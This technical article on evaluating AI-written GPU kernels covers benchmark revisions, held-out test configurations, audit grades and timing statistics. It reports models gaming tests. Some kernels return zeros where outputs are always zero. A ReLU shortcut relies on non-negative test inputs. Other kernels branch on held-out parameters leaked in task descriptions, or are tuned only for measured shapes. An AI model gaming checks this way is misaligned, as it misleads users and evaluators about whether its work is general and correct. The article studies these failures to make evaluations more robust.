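*KernelBench-Verified* reports as its main result that GPT-5.5's average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88 under the new protocol. Most of this fall is unrelated to narrow kernels. The protocol also switches on TF32 in the PyTorch baseline, as many users already do. In this mode, PyTorch runs 32-bit matrix multiplications on Tensor Cores with slightly reduced precision. Against the old baseline, a kernel could look very fast just because it used Tensor Cores and PyTorch did not.

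On the second level, where matrix multiplications and convolutions take most of the time, the new baseline cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the changed values then lowered it to 0.85. The changed values had a larger effect on single operations, where they cut the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. The new baseline then lowered it to 0.90.

A few extreme cases account for much of the drop in average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17. In a geometric mean over 100 problems, a single speedup of 374 raises the average by about 6%. If the ReLU shortcut's replacement ran at about PyTorch's speed, removing the shortcut could explain more than a third of the drop.

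The same evaluation in a 16-bit format suggests that the baseline was the main cause. PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default in that format, so its baseline was already realistic. GPT-5.5's kernels for the second level had to pass tests on the same four sets of values, and they were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch.

### KernelBench v0.1

*KernelBench v0.1* describes how Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab revised its benchmark, with larger inputs for many tasks, repairs to flawed ones and a wider choice of test values. The old inputs were often so small that starting the kernel took longer than running it. PyTorch's ReLU, for example, took 0.013 milliseconds on an H100 at the old size and takes 6.97 milliseconds at the new one. The larger inputs make the timings more meaningful, but each task still has a single shape, so a kernel with a missing tail mask can still pass.

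Some of the repairs affect correctness directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had filtered out 43 tasks as unsuitable, including some whose outputs were about as small as the test's tolerance, so a kernel that returned only zeros could pass. The lab repaired most of the flawed tasks and replaced the rest. It also changed its recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, so they no longer carry hidden state from one call to the next.

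*KernelBench-Verified* found that at least three tasks still had outputs that were always zero, whatever the input, and removed them from its evaluation. GPT-5.5's kernels for these tasks returned zeros directly, for speedups of 34x to 235x. No test input could have rejected these kernels, because zero was always the correct answer.

The wider choice of values comes from an optional function, `rand_mix`, which can draw from several distributions, some with both positive and negative numbers and some with only positive ones. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the normal distribution as the default. About half of its values are negative, so the ReLU shortcut would fail on such inputs. But the version of Problem 19 that GPT-5.5 saw used uniform values between 0 and 1, so anyone who relies on the benchmark should check which distribution each task uses.

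The lab also recommends comparing every result with the hardware's limits. For example, multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices in 16-bit numbers on an H100 takes at least 0.138 milliseconds for the arithmetic, so a faster time means something is wrong. This check takes almost no effort and would flag the ReLU shortcut, but it can't catch a kernel like Gemini's lookup check, which really was fast on the measured configurations.

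### How many accepted kernels are wrong

The usual tests seem to accept a substantial share of faulty kernels. Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write more test cases for KernelBench's first level and found that the benchmark had overstated correctness there by 31%, according to *KernelBench-Verified*. They also pointed to inputs with unusual memory layouts and to kernels that might read the correct answer from leftover memory. The 31% is therefore not an estimate of overfitting to input shapes, and it comes from kernels written by older models.

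*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports a larger gap. It applied a stricter set of checks to 2,638 machine-written kernels that a public system had already accepted as correct. The new checks rejected 1,487 kernels that the standard test accepted, and accepted only 14 that it rejected. These faults were already in the kernels, unlike Sarkar's, which were planted. A sample of the verdicts was also checked by hand.

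Besides kernels that break when the shape changes, the stricter checks reject kernels that give slightly different results on each run, keep running sums in 16 bits where the reference uses 32, or return an ordinary number where the correct answer is "not a number". How serious these faults are depends on how the kernel is used. Someone whose data never contains infinities could safely use a kernel that mishandles them, while a missing tail mask would affect anyone whose rows vary in length. The total of 1,487 doesn't separate these two kinds of fault.

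## Choosing configurations the search cannot anticipate

A held-out test can reveal a wrong constant or a slow fallback path only if one of its configurations triggers it. To choose those configurations, the evaluator first states the domain that the kernel has to serve and lists the axes along which configurations in that domain vary. The evaluator then reserves some values on each axis, keeps them out of everything the model sees, and runs them once, on the final kernel.

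### From a domain to a set of tests

The domain comes first because it determines which tests are fair. Kyber, a public encryption standard, does its arithmetic modulo 3,329. Dilithium, a related standard for digital signatures, uses 8,380,417. Numbers below 3,329 fit in 12 bits, so a kernel can pack several of them into one 64-bit multiplication. Numbers below 8,380,417 need 23 bits, too many for this packing. If a kernel only has to support Kyber, the packing is a legitimate specialisation, and testing it with Dilithium's modulus would be unfair. That test is fair for the Kyber task in Gallego's experiments, which requires a kernel that reads the modulus at run time.

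The next step is to list the axes. The table lists them for an invented example, a matrix multiplication inside a language model. The weight matrix is always 4096 × 4096, while the number of input rows, M, varies with traffic from 1 to 8,192.

| Axis | Measured in the search | Held out | What the held-out value can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | M = 256, 1,024 and 4,096 | M = 2,741 | Branches for the measured sizes; a missing tail mask |
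| Aspect ratio | The same three | M = 3 | Tiles too large for a thin result |
| Alignment | Every row starts at a multiple of 16 bytes | Rows start 2 bytes later | Vectorised loads that assume alignment |
| Parameters | Weights in the usual order | Weights transposed | A faulty or untuned path for the other setting |
| Number format | 16-bit | 32-bit | Buffers that no longer fit in shared memory |
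| Data distribution | Normal, centred on zero | Mostly zeros, a few very large values | Overflow in 16-bit running sums |
| Calling context | The kernel runs alone, again and again | It runs between the model's other kernels | Speed that depended on data already in the cache |

The list omits the dimensions of the weight matrix because they are fixed in this domain. Calling context is probably the easiest axis to forget. For example, Opus 4.7's carry-less multiplication kernel became slow because the held-out mode used the same subroutine 15 times per thread instead of three.

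The best first tests change one axis at a time and keep the others at their measured settings. A test that changed the shape and the values together, for example, would have missed the ReLU shortcut. Some faults appear only when two things change at once, such as a tail mask missing only from the 32-bit path, so a few combined changes are worth adding. Seven single changes and three combined ones add ten runs to the roughly 30 that a search with ten rounds and three measured configurations already does.

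With only one held-out configuration per task, a kernel that passed Gallego's test may still be narrow on an axis the test left alone.

### Values a model is unlikely to guess

A held-out value that follows the same pattern as the measured ones cannot expose code that relies on the pattern. Lattices with sides of 192 and 1,536 exposed the branches for powers of two in GPT-5.5's fluid and Ising kernels, but a side of 512 might have run the special code and revealed nothing. The gravity simulation in *Metal-Sci* has measured sizes of 256, 1,024 and 2,048 bodies and a held-out size of 512, so a kernel that was fast only for powers of two would pass. A power of two can still expose a kernel that lists exact sizes, as the 256-sided cube did for fft3d.

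Even 192 and 1,536 are fairly regular numbers. They equal 3 × 64 and 3 × 512, so blocks of 64 elements fill both exactly, and testing with them would not expose a missing tail mask. A side of 1,531, which is prime, would leave a tail for any block size, but the domain may require an even side, as a checkerboard update on a lattice with wraparound edges does. In that case, 1,530 would be better.

The pattern that a held-out size should break may also depend on another parameter. One of the cryptography tasks builds a Merkle tree, in which each parent is a hash of its children. The measured trees have two children per parent, while the held-out tree has four, with 2¹⁹ leaves. If the number of leaves were a power of four, such as 2¹⁸ or 2²⁰, every parent would have exactly four children. With 2¹⁹ leaves, the top parent has only two, so the kernel must fill the empty places with zeros. All three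 models' kernels handled this correctly.

Drawing a value at random is safer than picking one by hand, because people also tend to favour certain numbers. If the draw covers 100,000 equally likely sizes, a kernel with branches for ten guessed sizes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a branch for the one drawn.

Choosing test values at random doesn't help when there are only a few to choose from. The common moduli for Kyber-like transforms form a short public list: 3,329 for Kyber, 8,380,417 for Dilithium, 12,289 for Falcon, and a few others. A model that can reproduce this list can write a branch for each modulus, and then it doesn't matter which one the tester picks. The modulus is an *enumerable axis*, one whose likely values are few enough to guess. Gallego proves, for a simplified search, that branches on exact values are a serious threat only on such axes. When the list is very short,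 the tester can measure the kernel at every value during the search and save the held-out tests for axes with more possible values.

A kernel has to inspect the data to recognise its distribution, as in the bucket-scatter task, so the distribution is harder to branch on than a modulus or a size.

### Three task descriptions that named the held-out case

Three of Gallego's 12 cryptography task descriptions revealed the held-out configuration by mistake. In the Keccak task, the measured configurations computed the standard hash SHA3-256. The description stated that the held-out one would use SHAKE128, a variant with a longer output, and gave its parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kernel had a branch for exactly those parameters, with the comment "SHAKE128 Fast Path". The Kyber description listed the modulus as "3329 or 8380417", and GPT-5.5 wrote separate code for each. The description for WOTS,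 a signature scheme built on long chains of hashes, gave the held-out hash width of 32 bytes. Both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote a branch for that width.

These are the four doubtful cases among the 37 transfers. Their passes show only that the models had read the description.

Gallego ran 18 new searches to measure the effect of the mistake. Each of the three models worked on each of the three tasks twice, once with the original description and once with the held-out case removed from everything the model saw. The tests stayed the same. The table gives speedups over the seed on the held-out configuration, with an asterisk where the final kernel had a branch for that configuration.

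| Task | Model | Held-out case disclosed | Held-out case removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak | Opus 4.7 | 14.03 | 15.95 |
| Keccak | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.30* | 11.01 |
| Keccak | GPT-5.5 | 10.49* | 10.53 |
| Kyber | Opus 4.7 | wrong result | 2.29 |
| Kyber | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| Kyber | GPT-5.5 | 2.31* | 0.68 |
| WOTS | Opus 4.7 | 17.43 | 16.82 |
| WOTS | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.33* | 20.32 |
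| WOTS | GPT-5.5 | 20.90 | 20.79* |

With the disclosure, four of the nine final kernels had a branch for the held-out case. When the same models worked on the same tasks without the disclosure, none of those four branches appeared. Yet the number of kernels that passed, meaning they were correct and at least 1.05 times as fast as the seed, barely changed, from seven of nine with the disclosure to eight of nine without it.

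The pass count stayed flat partly because most of the branches were unnecessary. In Keccak and WOTS, the held-out case uses the same core computation as the measured ones, so general code also ran 10 to 20 times as fast as the seed. In Kyber, changing the modulus changes the arithmetic. With the disclosure, GPT-5.5's kernel had a tuned path for the held-out modulus, 8,380,417, and ran at 2.31 times the seed's speed. Without it, the model tuned its kernel for 3,329, and the speed at the held-out modulus fell to 0.68 times the seed's.

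One kernel looked general only because the model knew the test, so the disclosure was not as harmless as the pass counts alone suggest. The fall from 2.31 to 0.68, taken alone, exaggerates the damage, since six of the nine pairs of model and task passed both ways. Evaluators need to read the code as well as count the passes, because a disclosure can make some of a benchmark's passes meaningless without changing the total.

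The experiment is stronger evidence about the branches than about the speeds, because each result in the table comes from a single search. The other two Kyber kernels moved in the opposite direction, from failing to passing, though neither model wrote a branch for the held-out modulus in either version. In the original searches, which used the same disclosed description, those two models' Kyber kernels had passed with speedups of 2.21 and 3.96. Chance alone can therefore turn a pass into a failure on this task, and some of GPT-5.5's fall could be chance too. However, GPT-5.5 wrote the branch in both of its disclosed searches and passed both times (with speedups of 4.08 and 2.31), which supports Gallego's explanation. Repeating each Kyber search ten times would give much stronger evidence.

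An automatic check can prevent this kind of leak. For the new searches, the harness compared its prompts with a list of forbidden values. Such a check should cover both the task description and the feedback messages, which label each configuration with a name that contains its parameters, such as "poseidon2_t3_B4K". Error messages can also reveal the parameters, and an agent with access to the file system can open the test files.

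### A guess that did no harm

In the redacted WOTS task, GPT-5.5 wrote a branch that covered a held-out case, even though that case had not been disclosed. The branch handled a range of hash widths that included 32 bytes, while the measured width was 16. The model could have known about 32 from its training data, because it is a standard width in SPHINCS+, a published signature scheme.

The kernel was still about as fast on the held-out configuration, with a speedup of 20.8 compared with 20.7 on the measured ones, because GPT-5.5 had tuned the code for every width on its list. A list of branches causes trouble when the model tunes only the measured one. Anyone whose hash widths are on GPT-5.5's list gets a fast kernel, but the held-out test doesn't cover widths that are not on the list, so it no longer measures how general the kernel is.

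None of the three redacted Kyber kernels had a branch for 8,380,417, although that modulus is just as public. Gallego advises treating every enumerable axis as already compromised. In these nine redacted searches, however, a model guessed the held-out value only once, and the guess did no harm. The advice is still sensible because it takes little effort to follow and models are likely to get better at guessing. The held-out values of both suites are also public now, so future models may have seen them in training.

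### Writing kernels without seeing the test inputs

A more drastic approach is to hide the measured configurations as well. For the four kernels it had classed as genuine hacks, *KernelBench-Verified* removed from the prompt the code that generates the test inputs and the values of all batch sizes and other dimensions. The model received only the PyTorch code to replace and a note on what each dimension means, such as "(batch_size, sequence_length, input_size)". The tests stayed the same, and none of the four new kernels contained the old shortcut. For example, the new cumulative product used a general parallel method instead of stopping when the product reached zero.

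This evidence is weaker than it looks. *KernelBench-Verified* attributes all four hacks to the model's knowledge of the test, but only the cumulative product clearly depended on that knowledge. The hinge-loss kernel's mix-up of rows and columns could be an ordinary indexing mistake. The third kernel replaced a normalisation with a constant computed at run time from the number of clusters, and the fourth, a recurrent network, started from zeros instead of random numbers. A second attempt with the original prompt might also have fixed some of these, but the paper reports no such comparison.

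Hiding the inputs prevents the model from tuning its code to a shape that really is fixed. Without the number of channels in the prompt, GPT-5.5 would have had to guess it to unroll the loop in its Problem 92 kernel. Lange and colleagues sometimes got faster kernels by stating the input shape, which also suggests that hiding it can reduce speed. *KernelBench-Verified* lists its four replacements as fixed without saying how fast they are, so the size of the loss is unknown. Someone also has to write the notes on dimensions by hand for each problem, which is why the method covered only four of the 250.

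A compromise would be to tell the model which dimensions are fixed and hide the rest. For Problem 92, the prompt would state the 64 channels but not the batch size, the image size or the distribution of the values. The kernel could still use the unrolled loop, but the model would not see the details that a shortcut could exploit.

Hiding the test inputs from the model helps less in a search loop than in a single attempt, because selection still favours code that suits the measured configurations. A kernel can also read its input shape at run time, so a model that has learned the usual benchmark sizes can write branches for them. A loop therefore needs held-out tests even if its prompts do not reveal the test inputs.

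### How AMD and Google hold out shapes

Agent Kernel Arena, AMD's benchmark for coding agents that optimise kernels, has an optional module for held-out shapes. According to AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026), the benchmark's normal commands do not run this module, so someone has to start it by hand after a run has finished. A coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or Cursor) invents new shapes for each task, and the module inserts them into the task's existing tests, in a place that depends on the type of task.

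| Task type | Source of the tasks | What the module replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a Triton kernel | vLLM | The list of test shapes in the task's runner script |
| Improve a Triton kernel | ROCmBench | The parameter lists in the test declarations |
| Improve a kernel in HIP, AMD's GPU language | GPU MODE | The function that generates the inputs |
| Translate PyTorch code into HIP | GPU MODE | The function that generates the inputs |

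The module runs both the original kernel and the optimised one on the new shapes. If only the optimised kernel fails, the optimisation broke something. If both fail, the new shape may lie outside what the task supports. AMD therefore reports how often the optimised kernel is correct when the original is. Suppose the original passes on 45 of 50 tasks and the optimised kernel passes on 36 of those 45, a rate of 80%. Dividing by all 50 would give 72% and count the original kernel's five failures against the optimisation. The module also reports how much of the speedup remains on the new shapes.

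Running the original kernel as a control is good practice, but the design has three weaknesses. Someone has to start this step by hand, so it is easy to skip. The module is designed to change only shapes, so it would miss the ReLU shortcut. A coding agent also chooses the shapes, and it may choose ones that a similar agent would have prepared for. The run name in AMD's sample commands suggests that Claude Code optimised the kernels, and Claude Code also chooses the test shapes. Drawing shapes at random from a stated range would avoid this problem.

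The module saves the shapes in a folder that Git ignores, which keeps them out of the public repository. An agent working on the same machine can still read them, so generating them after the search ends is safer.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a better way to choose tile sizes in a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. The search produced a heuristic, a short program that picks a tile size for any input shape. The researchers collected shapes from the kernel's actual users and measured candidate heuristics on half of them during the search. They kept the other half to test whether the finished heuristic worked on shapes it had not been tuned for. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the kernel became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The published speedup is one overall figure, so it doesn't show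 how the two halves compared.

Real shapes define the domain automatically, and someone will notice a gain on them. But splitting them into halves is a mild test, because both halves come from the same users and models, and many held-out shapes probably closely resemble measured ones. The split can reveal a heuristic that memorised individual shapes, but not one that would do badly on next year's models. Novikov and colleagues, working on job scheduling in Google's data centres, used historical records for the search and tested the result on recent workloads not used in the search. The same split by date would work well for kernel shapes, because a new kernel will run on future traffic.

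### When a held-out result changes the kernel

A configuration is no longer held out once someone uses its result to change the kernel. Suppose a developer sees that the fft3d kernel runs at 0.23 times the seed's speed on a cube with a side of 256, and asks the model to fix it. The model adds fast code for 256, and the kernel passes. A cube with a side of 512 may still take the slow path, but the test at 256 can no longer reveal this because 256 is now a measured configuration.

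Held-out tests can overstate a kernel's speed even if the model never sees the results. Suppose a developer runs ten searches and keeps the final kernel with the best held-out speed. If all ten kernels are equally fast and the timing noise has a standard deviation of 5%, the winner will look about 8% faster than it is, on average.

*KernelBench-Verified* warns of the same problem in a loop with feedback, where a model that learns which hidden test failed could adjust its code to that test without fixing the underlying bug. The paper's four sets of input values are fixed and public, so models could also learn to expect them. The paper suggests having a language model read each finished kernel and write new inputs aimed at its weak points. The search cannot anticipate these inputs because they don't exist until it has ended. However, they are chosen to cause failures, so the failure rate would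 show how many kernels can be broken, not how often users would run into a problem.

Once a held-out result has influenced the kernel, the tester should move that configuration to the measured set, where it can still catch later regressions, and choose a new one for the next final test. It is easy to draw another random value on a large axis such as size, but a short public list soon runs out. If the only choices are the Kyber, Dilithium and Falcon moduli, and the search already uses Kyber's, the second revision uses up the last one.

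## Measuring transfer and finding the cause of a failure

A tester who gets only one clean run on a held-out configuration should time the kernel there as well as check its output. Gallego classed nine of the sixteen failures to transfer as fitted to a configuration. All nine kernels gave correct results on the held-out configuration, but eight ran slower than the seed there. Checking correctness alone would have caught only two of the sixteen failures.

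*KernelBench-Verified* leaves its changed input values untimed to stay comparable with earlier KernelBench results, so it would miss slowdowns like these.

The tester also has to time the seed on the held-out configuration, because the new kernel's speed alone doesn't show whether it improves on the seed. GPT-5.5's kernels for fft3d and hmc reached 8.5% and 10.2% of the roofline on their held-out configurations, but the fft3d kernel ran at 0.23 times the seed's speed and the hmc kernel at 18.6 times.

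### When there is little speed left to gain

A kernel can also fail to transfer because the seed is already about as fast as the chip allows. If the seed reaches a fraction f of the roofline, no kernel can be more than 1/f times as fast as the seed.

This happened to Opus 4.7's kernel for the wave equation task (wave3d). Its measured speedup of 1.26 came from the smallest grid, where arithmetic limited performance. On the held-out grid, memory bandwidth limited performance, and the seed already reached 97% of the roofline. The largest possible speedup was 1 / 0.97, or about 1.03, so no kernel could have met the threshold of 1.05. No kernel can meet that threshold if the seed is above about 95% of the roofline. A tester can check for this before the search by timing the seed, and choose a different held-out configuration if necessary.

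The table compares four kernels on their held-out grids. The seed's fractions come from dividing each kernel's fraction by its speedup.

| Kernel | Seed's fraction of the roofline | New kernel's fraction | Largest possible speedup | Actual speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave equation, Opus 4.7 | 97% | 97% | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Fluid, GPT-5.5 | 81% | 82% | 1.23 | 1.01 |
| Fluid, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 93% | 1.23 | 1.16 |
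| fft3d, GPT-5.5 | 37% | 8.5% | 2.7 | 0.23 |

The wave kernel and GPT-5.5's fluid kernel both gained almost nothing. The wave kernel had no room to improve, but the fluid kernel did, since Gemini's was faster on the same grid.

The roofline is an imperfect estimate of how much faster a kernel can get. It assumes that data comes from main memory, and Opus 4.7's fluid kernel reached 122% of it on a grid small enough to stay in the cache. Each step of the held-out wave simulation moves about 25 MB, close to the chip's 24 MB cache, so the limit of 1.03 is approximate. For other operations, the roofline can be far too high, so a kernel at 60% of it may have little room to improve.

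Some researchers therefore use tighter limits. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) calculates a minimum run time for each problem and scores a kernel by how much of the gap between a baseline and that minimum it closes. A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1.0. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) estimated the minimum more directly for most of its kernels, by timing probe kernels that only loaded the necessary weights. The finished kernels took 1.11 to 1.25 times as long as this estimated minimum.

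### Five explanations for a failure

Gallego audited every failure and graded each one by working down a fixed list and choosing the first grade whose conditions the kernel met.

| Grade | Evidence it needs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to a configuration | A branch, fixed size or tuned routine that favours the measured configurations, while the held-out one gets correct results from neglected code | 9 |
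| Wrong on an unmeasured path | A confirmed fault in code that no measured configuration runs | 2 |
| Written for a disclosed test | A task description that reveals the held-out configuration, and code for it that the held-out run uses | 0 |
| Fitted to data statistics | A general strategy whose gains appear only at the measured sizes or data distribution, although the held-out configuration had room for a gain | 3 |
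| Benign | General code, and a shortfall that hardware limits or timing noise can explain | 2 |

Every grade also needs timings that show which configurations produced the gain. The model's written reasoning can support a grade, but the auditor could not rely on it alone. It would not have helped with Opus 4.7's carry-less multiplication kernel, because the model never mentioned the held-out mode.

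The name "fitted to data statistics" is slightly misleading, because only one of the three kernels, Gemini's for bucket scatter, depended on the distribution of the data. The other two, Opus 4.7's for the Ising model and the fluid simulation, had scheduling choices that suited some grid sizes better than others.

A kernel with fast code for the held-out configuration usually passes, so no failure has the disclosed-test grade. The four kernels with this grade are all among the 37 transfers. Not counting the two benign cases as failures lowers the failure rate from 30% to 26% (14 of 53). Then counting the four disclosed cases as failures raises it to 34% (18 of 53), though some of those kernels would probably have passed without the disclosure.

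The audit covered the sixteen failures and five suspicious passes, but not the other 32 wins. Some of those may also be narrow. GPT-5.5's hmc kernel, for example, has special code for 8, 16, 24 and 32 dimensions and a general path for everything else. The held-out run used 24 dimensions, so it didn't measure the speed of the general path.

### How far to trust the grades

The auditor was a language model, Claude Fable 5, which examined each kernel in a separate session. Gallego checked every piece of code and every constant the auditor cited against the original files, and reviewed all the grades. These checks matter because Anthropic made both the auditor and Opus 4.7, which wrote six of the sixteen failed kernels. The files are public, so anyone can regrade the kernels.

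A second language model then graded the same 21 cases without seeing the first grades. The two agreed on 15. *Cohen's kappa* corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 15/21 or 71%, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, about 25%. This gives a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is reasonable agreement for five categories, but 21 cases is a small sample, and two language models may make the same mistakes.

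One of the six disagreements exposed an error. The first set of grades had grouped Opus 4.7's WOTS kernel with those written for a disclosed test, although it sends both hash widths through the same tuned code. Gallego corrected this and kept the original grade in the other five cases:

- For Gemini's sumcheck kernel and Opus 4.7's carry-less multiplication kernel, both graders described the same cause. They disagreed on whether a kernel with no new branch can count as fitted to a configuration.
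- For GPT-5.5's Kyber kernel, they disagreed on whether a description that lists two possible moduli discloses the held-out one.
- For Opus 4.7's Ising and fluid kernels, the second grader thought the small losses were noise and called both benign.

With the second grader's answers, the counts in the table would be 7, 2, 0, 3 and 4. The number of benign failures would double, but 12 of the 16 would still be narrow or wrong.

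The border between "fitted to data statistics" and "benign" is the least certain part of the scheme. Gallego says that the gain of Opus 4.7's fluid kernel was concentrated on the smallest grids. But in Gallego's earlier paper, that kernel's largest lead over Gemini's kernel, 18%, was on the largest grid measured. Gemini's kernel is only a rough substitute for the seed, so it remains unclear whether the gain over the seed was concentrated on the smallest grids.

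A grade also applies to a single kernel, and another search may produce a different kernel. In the three repeated searches described earlier, one failure recurred for a different reason and one win did not recur. Nine searches in the disclosure experiment also repeated original searches, and two of the nine failed where the original had passed. One search is therefore weak evidence of how a given model will do on a given task.

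### Searching the source code

The quickest audit is a text search for branches that depend on the configuration. Gallego recommends it as a first filter because it takes seconds and needs no GPU. Going by his descriptions, about half of the sixteen failed kernels contain such a branch. The search should cover any condition that involves a parameter, because a branch that checks for powers of two may not contain 256 or any other measured size.

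A search like this would miss the carry-less multiplication kernel, the wrong Barrett constant and the three kernels fitted to data statistics. It would also be of little help with Gemini's sumcheck kernel, because the task itself requires a branch on the prime.

It also produces false alarms. Opus 4.7's kernel for the Poseidon2 hash branches on the hash's width, but the model tuned the code equally for all three supported widths. The kernel narrowly transferred, with a held-out speedup of 1.06.

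A match is therefore a reason to run another test. If a kernel has special code for 8, 16, 24 and 32 dimensions, the tester can run it with 20.

### How uncertain the failure rate is

The range of 20% to 44% given earlier for the failure rate is a *Wilson interval*, which comes from this formula:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

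With p̂ = 16/53, n = 53 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the result is 0.315 ± 0.120.

The formula ignores that many wins share a task. For example, neither Ising win transferred, while all three wins on elliptic-curve multiplication did. But grouping the wins by their 21 tasks raises the standard error only from 6.3 to 6.6 percentage points.

The formula does not account for the larger uncertainties. One author chose both the tasks and the held-out configurations, picking configurations that would expose particular shortcuts. For instance, the new curve in the elliptic-curve task changes three things that a model might have hard-coded. The 30% is therefore not an estimate of how often a typical user would run into a problem.

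The rate also weights all failures equally, whether a kernel returns wrong answers or merely matches the seed. The next table separates the sixteen by severity.

| Grade | Wrong results | Below half the seed's speed | 0.88 to 0.97 times the seed's speed | 1.00 to 1.02 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to a configuration | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong on an unmeasured path | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted to data statistics | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
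| Benign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Only four of the 53 wins (8%) gave wrong results or ran at less than half the seed's speed. The same formula gives an interval of about 3% to 18% for these serious failures.

### Separating slow kernels from noisy timings

Losses of a few percent are hard to distinguish from noise. Gallego reports that neither heat-equation search found anything faster than the seed, so the two kernels that ran at 0.86 and 0.82 times the seed's speed were the seed itself. These slowdowns must therefore be noise, and they are larger than any of the eight mild losses in the table.

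Not all eight are doubtful, because some tasks are much noisier than others. Repeated timings of the Poseidon2 seed varied by less than 1%, so GPT-5.5's Poseidon2 kernel, which ran at 0.92 times the seed's speed, is probably slower than the seed. The losses on the Ising model are less certain.

Much of the difference comes from run time. *Autotuning GPU Thread Block Sizes for Large-Scale Stencil Applications* (2026) explains that fixed overhead, such as launching the kernel, makes up a larger share of a short run. In Gallego's cryptography tasks, every configuration that took at least 5 milliseconds varied by less than 5%, while some that took under a millisecond varied by more.

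Timing noise therefore has to be measured separately for each shape. In *KernelBrain* (2026), the 99th-percentile run of a normalisation kernel on a small input took 25% longer than the median run, compared with 1% longer for a softmax on a very large array.

The GPU's clock speed can also change during a test. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026) describes a session in which it rose from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz. A harness that timed the seed at the start of that session and the new kernel at the end could have measured a 1.8x speedup for a compute-bound kernel that was no faster. Alternating between the two kernels avoids most of this error. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) instead locks the clock at a speed that the GPU can sustain under load.

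Chun used alternating runs to decide whether to accept a new kernel. Each of up to 11 pairs of runs gives g, the logarithm of the ratio of the new kernel's score to the current best kernel's. The new kernel passes if the mean of g divided by its standard error is at least 1.64. For example, if 11 pairs have a mean gain of 2% and a standard deviation of 3%, the standard error is 3% / √11 = 0.9% and the result is 2.2, so the kernel passes. A kernel that is no better than the current one will still pass more than one time in 20, so a loop that tries hundreds of kernels will accept some useless changes.

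A simple control is to time the seed against itself. *KREX* (2026) similarly uses a second run under normal conditions to show how much timings vary on their own. If two runs of the seed differ by 10% at some shape, a held-out speedup of 0.94 there is weak evidence that the new kernel is slower.

### What to report for each shape

An average speedup hides most of this information, so a report should give the results for each shape separately. Lin and colleagues often use about 16 shapes per problem, which is few enough to print every result.

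| Figure for each shape | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Measured or held out, and whether the model could have known it | Whether the result is evidence of transfer |
| Largest error, and the tolerance | Whether the kernel is correct, and by what margin |
| Run times of the new kernel, the seed and a tuned library | How much the search gained, and whether the kernel is worth using |
| Spread of repeated timings, and the seed timed against itself | Which differences are larger than the noise |
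| Fractions of the roofline for the seed and the new kernel | How much room there was for a gain |
| Peak memory use | Whether the kernel will fit on the GPU |
| Cause of any failure, with the code and timings that support it | Whether the code is narrow or had no room to improve |

The table should include memory use because a faster kernel may need more memory. *KernelBench-Verified* found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. Such a kernel could run well at the measured shape but run out of memory at a larger one.

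The report should also name the chip. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), the share of correct model-written kernels that were slower than PyTorch ranged from 18% on NVIDIA's A100 to 76% on its L20. For the median kernel, the speedup on the best GPU was 2.15 times the speedup on the worst. Someone with a different chip would therefore need to time the kernel again at every shape.

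## How this failure differs from ordinary generalisation error

A kernel that is fast on the shapes it was tested on and slow on others resembles a case of *generalisation error*, which in statistics ordinarily means the gap between average performance on a sample and average performance on the population from which the sample was independently drawn. If an image classifier labels 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen photos correctly, its accuracy on the whole population is probably within two percentage points of 90%. A sample four times as large would halve that margin.

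Gallego writes this down for programs. Let ξ be one test case (a configuration together with its input data), P₀ the distribution of test cases in the population, and Y(c, ξ) the score of program c on that case, such as its fraction of the roofline. The population score J and the sample score Ĵ over N test cases are

$$J(c)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P_0}\,Y(c,\xi),\qquad \widehat J(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Y(c,\xi_i)$$

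and the generalisation error is Ĵ(c) − J(c). If the program existed before anyone drew the sample, this error is zero on average and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A kernel search breaks most of the assumptions behind that result.

### Shapes that someone chose

Gallego picked the cube sides 32, 64 and 128 for the fft3d task rather than drawing them at random. There is no list of all the cubes that people transform, weighted by how often they transform each one. Without that population, there is no population score to estimate, so the three measurements can't provide a margin of error.

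A chosen set of shapes can still be better than a random one. A tester who knows where kernels tend to break will include an awkward row length that a small random sample could easily miss. But the result depends on the tester's judgement, and statistics can't measure how good that judgement was. Google's search for tile sizes came closer to the textbook setting for generalisation error, because it used shapes from the kernel's real users.

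The numbers inside the arrays usually are a random sample, but they provide evidence only about the shape at which the test runs. Suppose a test draws s shapes at random and runs n random inputs at each one. The variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{\tau^2}{s}+\frac{\omega^2}{s\,n}$$

where τ² is the variance between shapes and ω² the variance between inputs at the same shape. With a single shape, going from five inputs to 100 shrinks only the ω² term. If a kernel reaches 60% of the roofline on half the shapes in its domain and 20% on the other half, a test at one shape will report about 60% or about 20%, however many inputs it uses. The true average is 40%. It is like polling a thousand people in one town to predict a national election.

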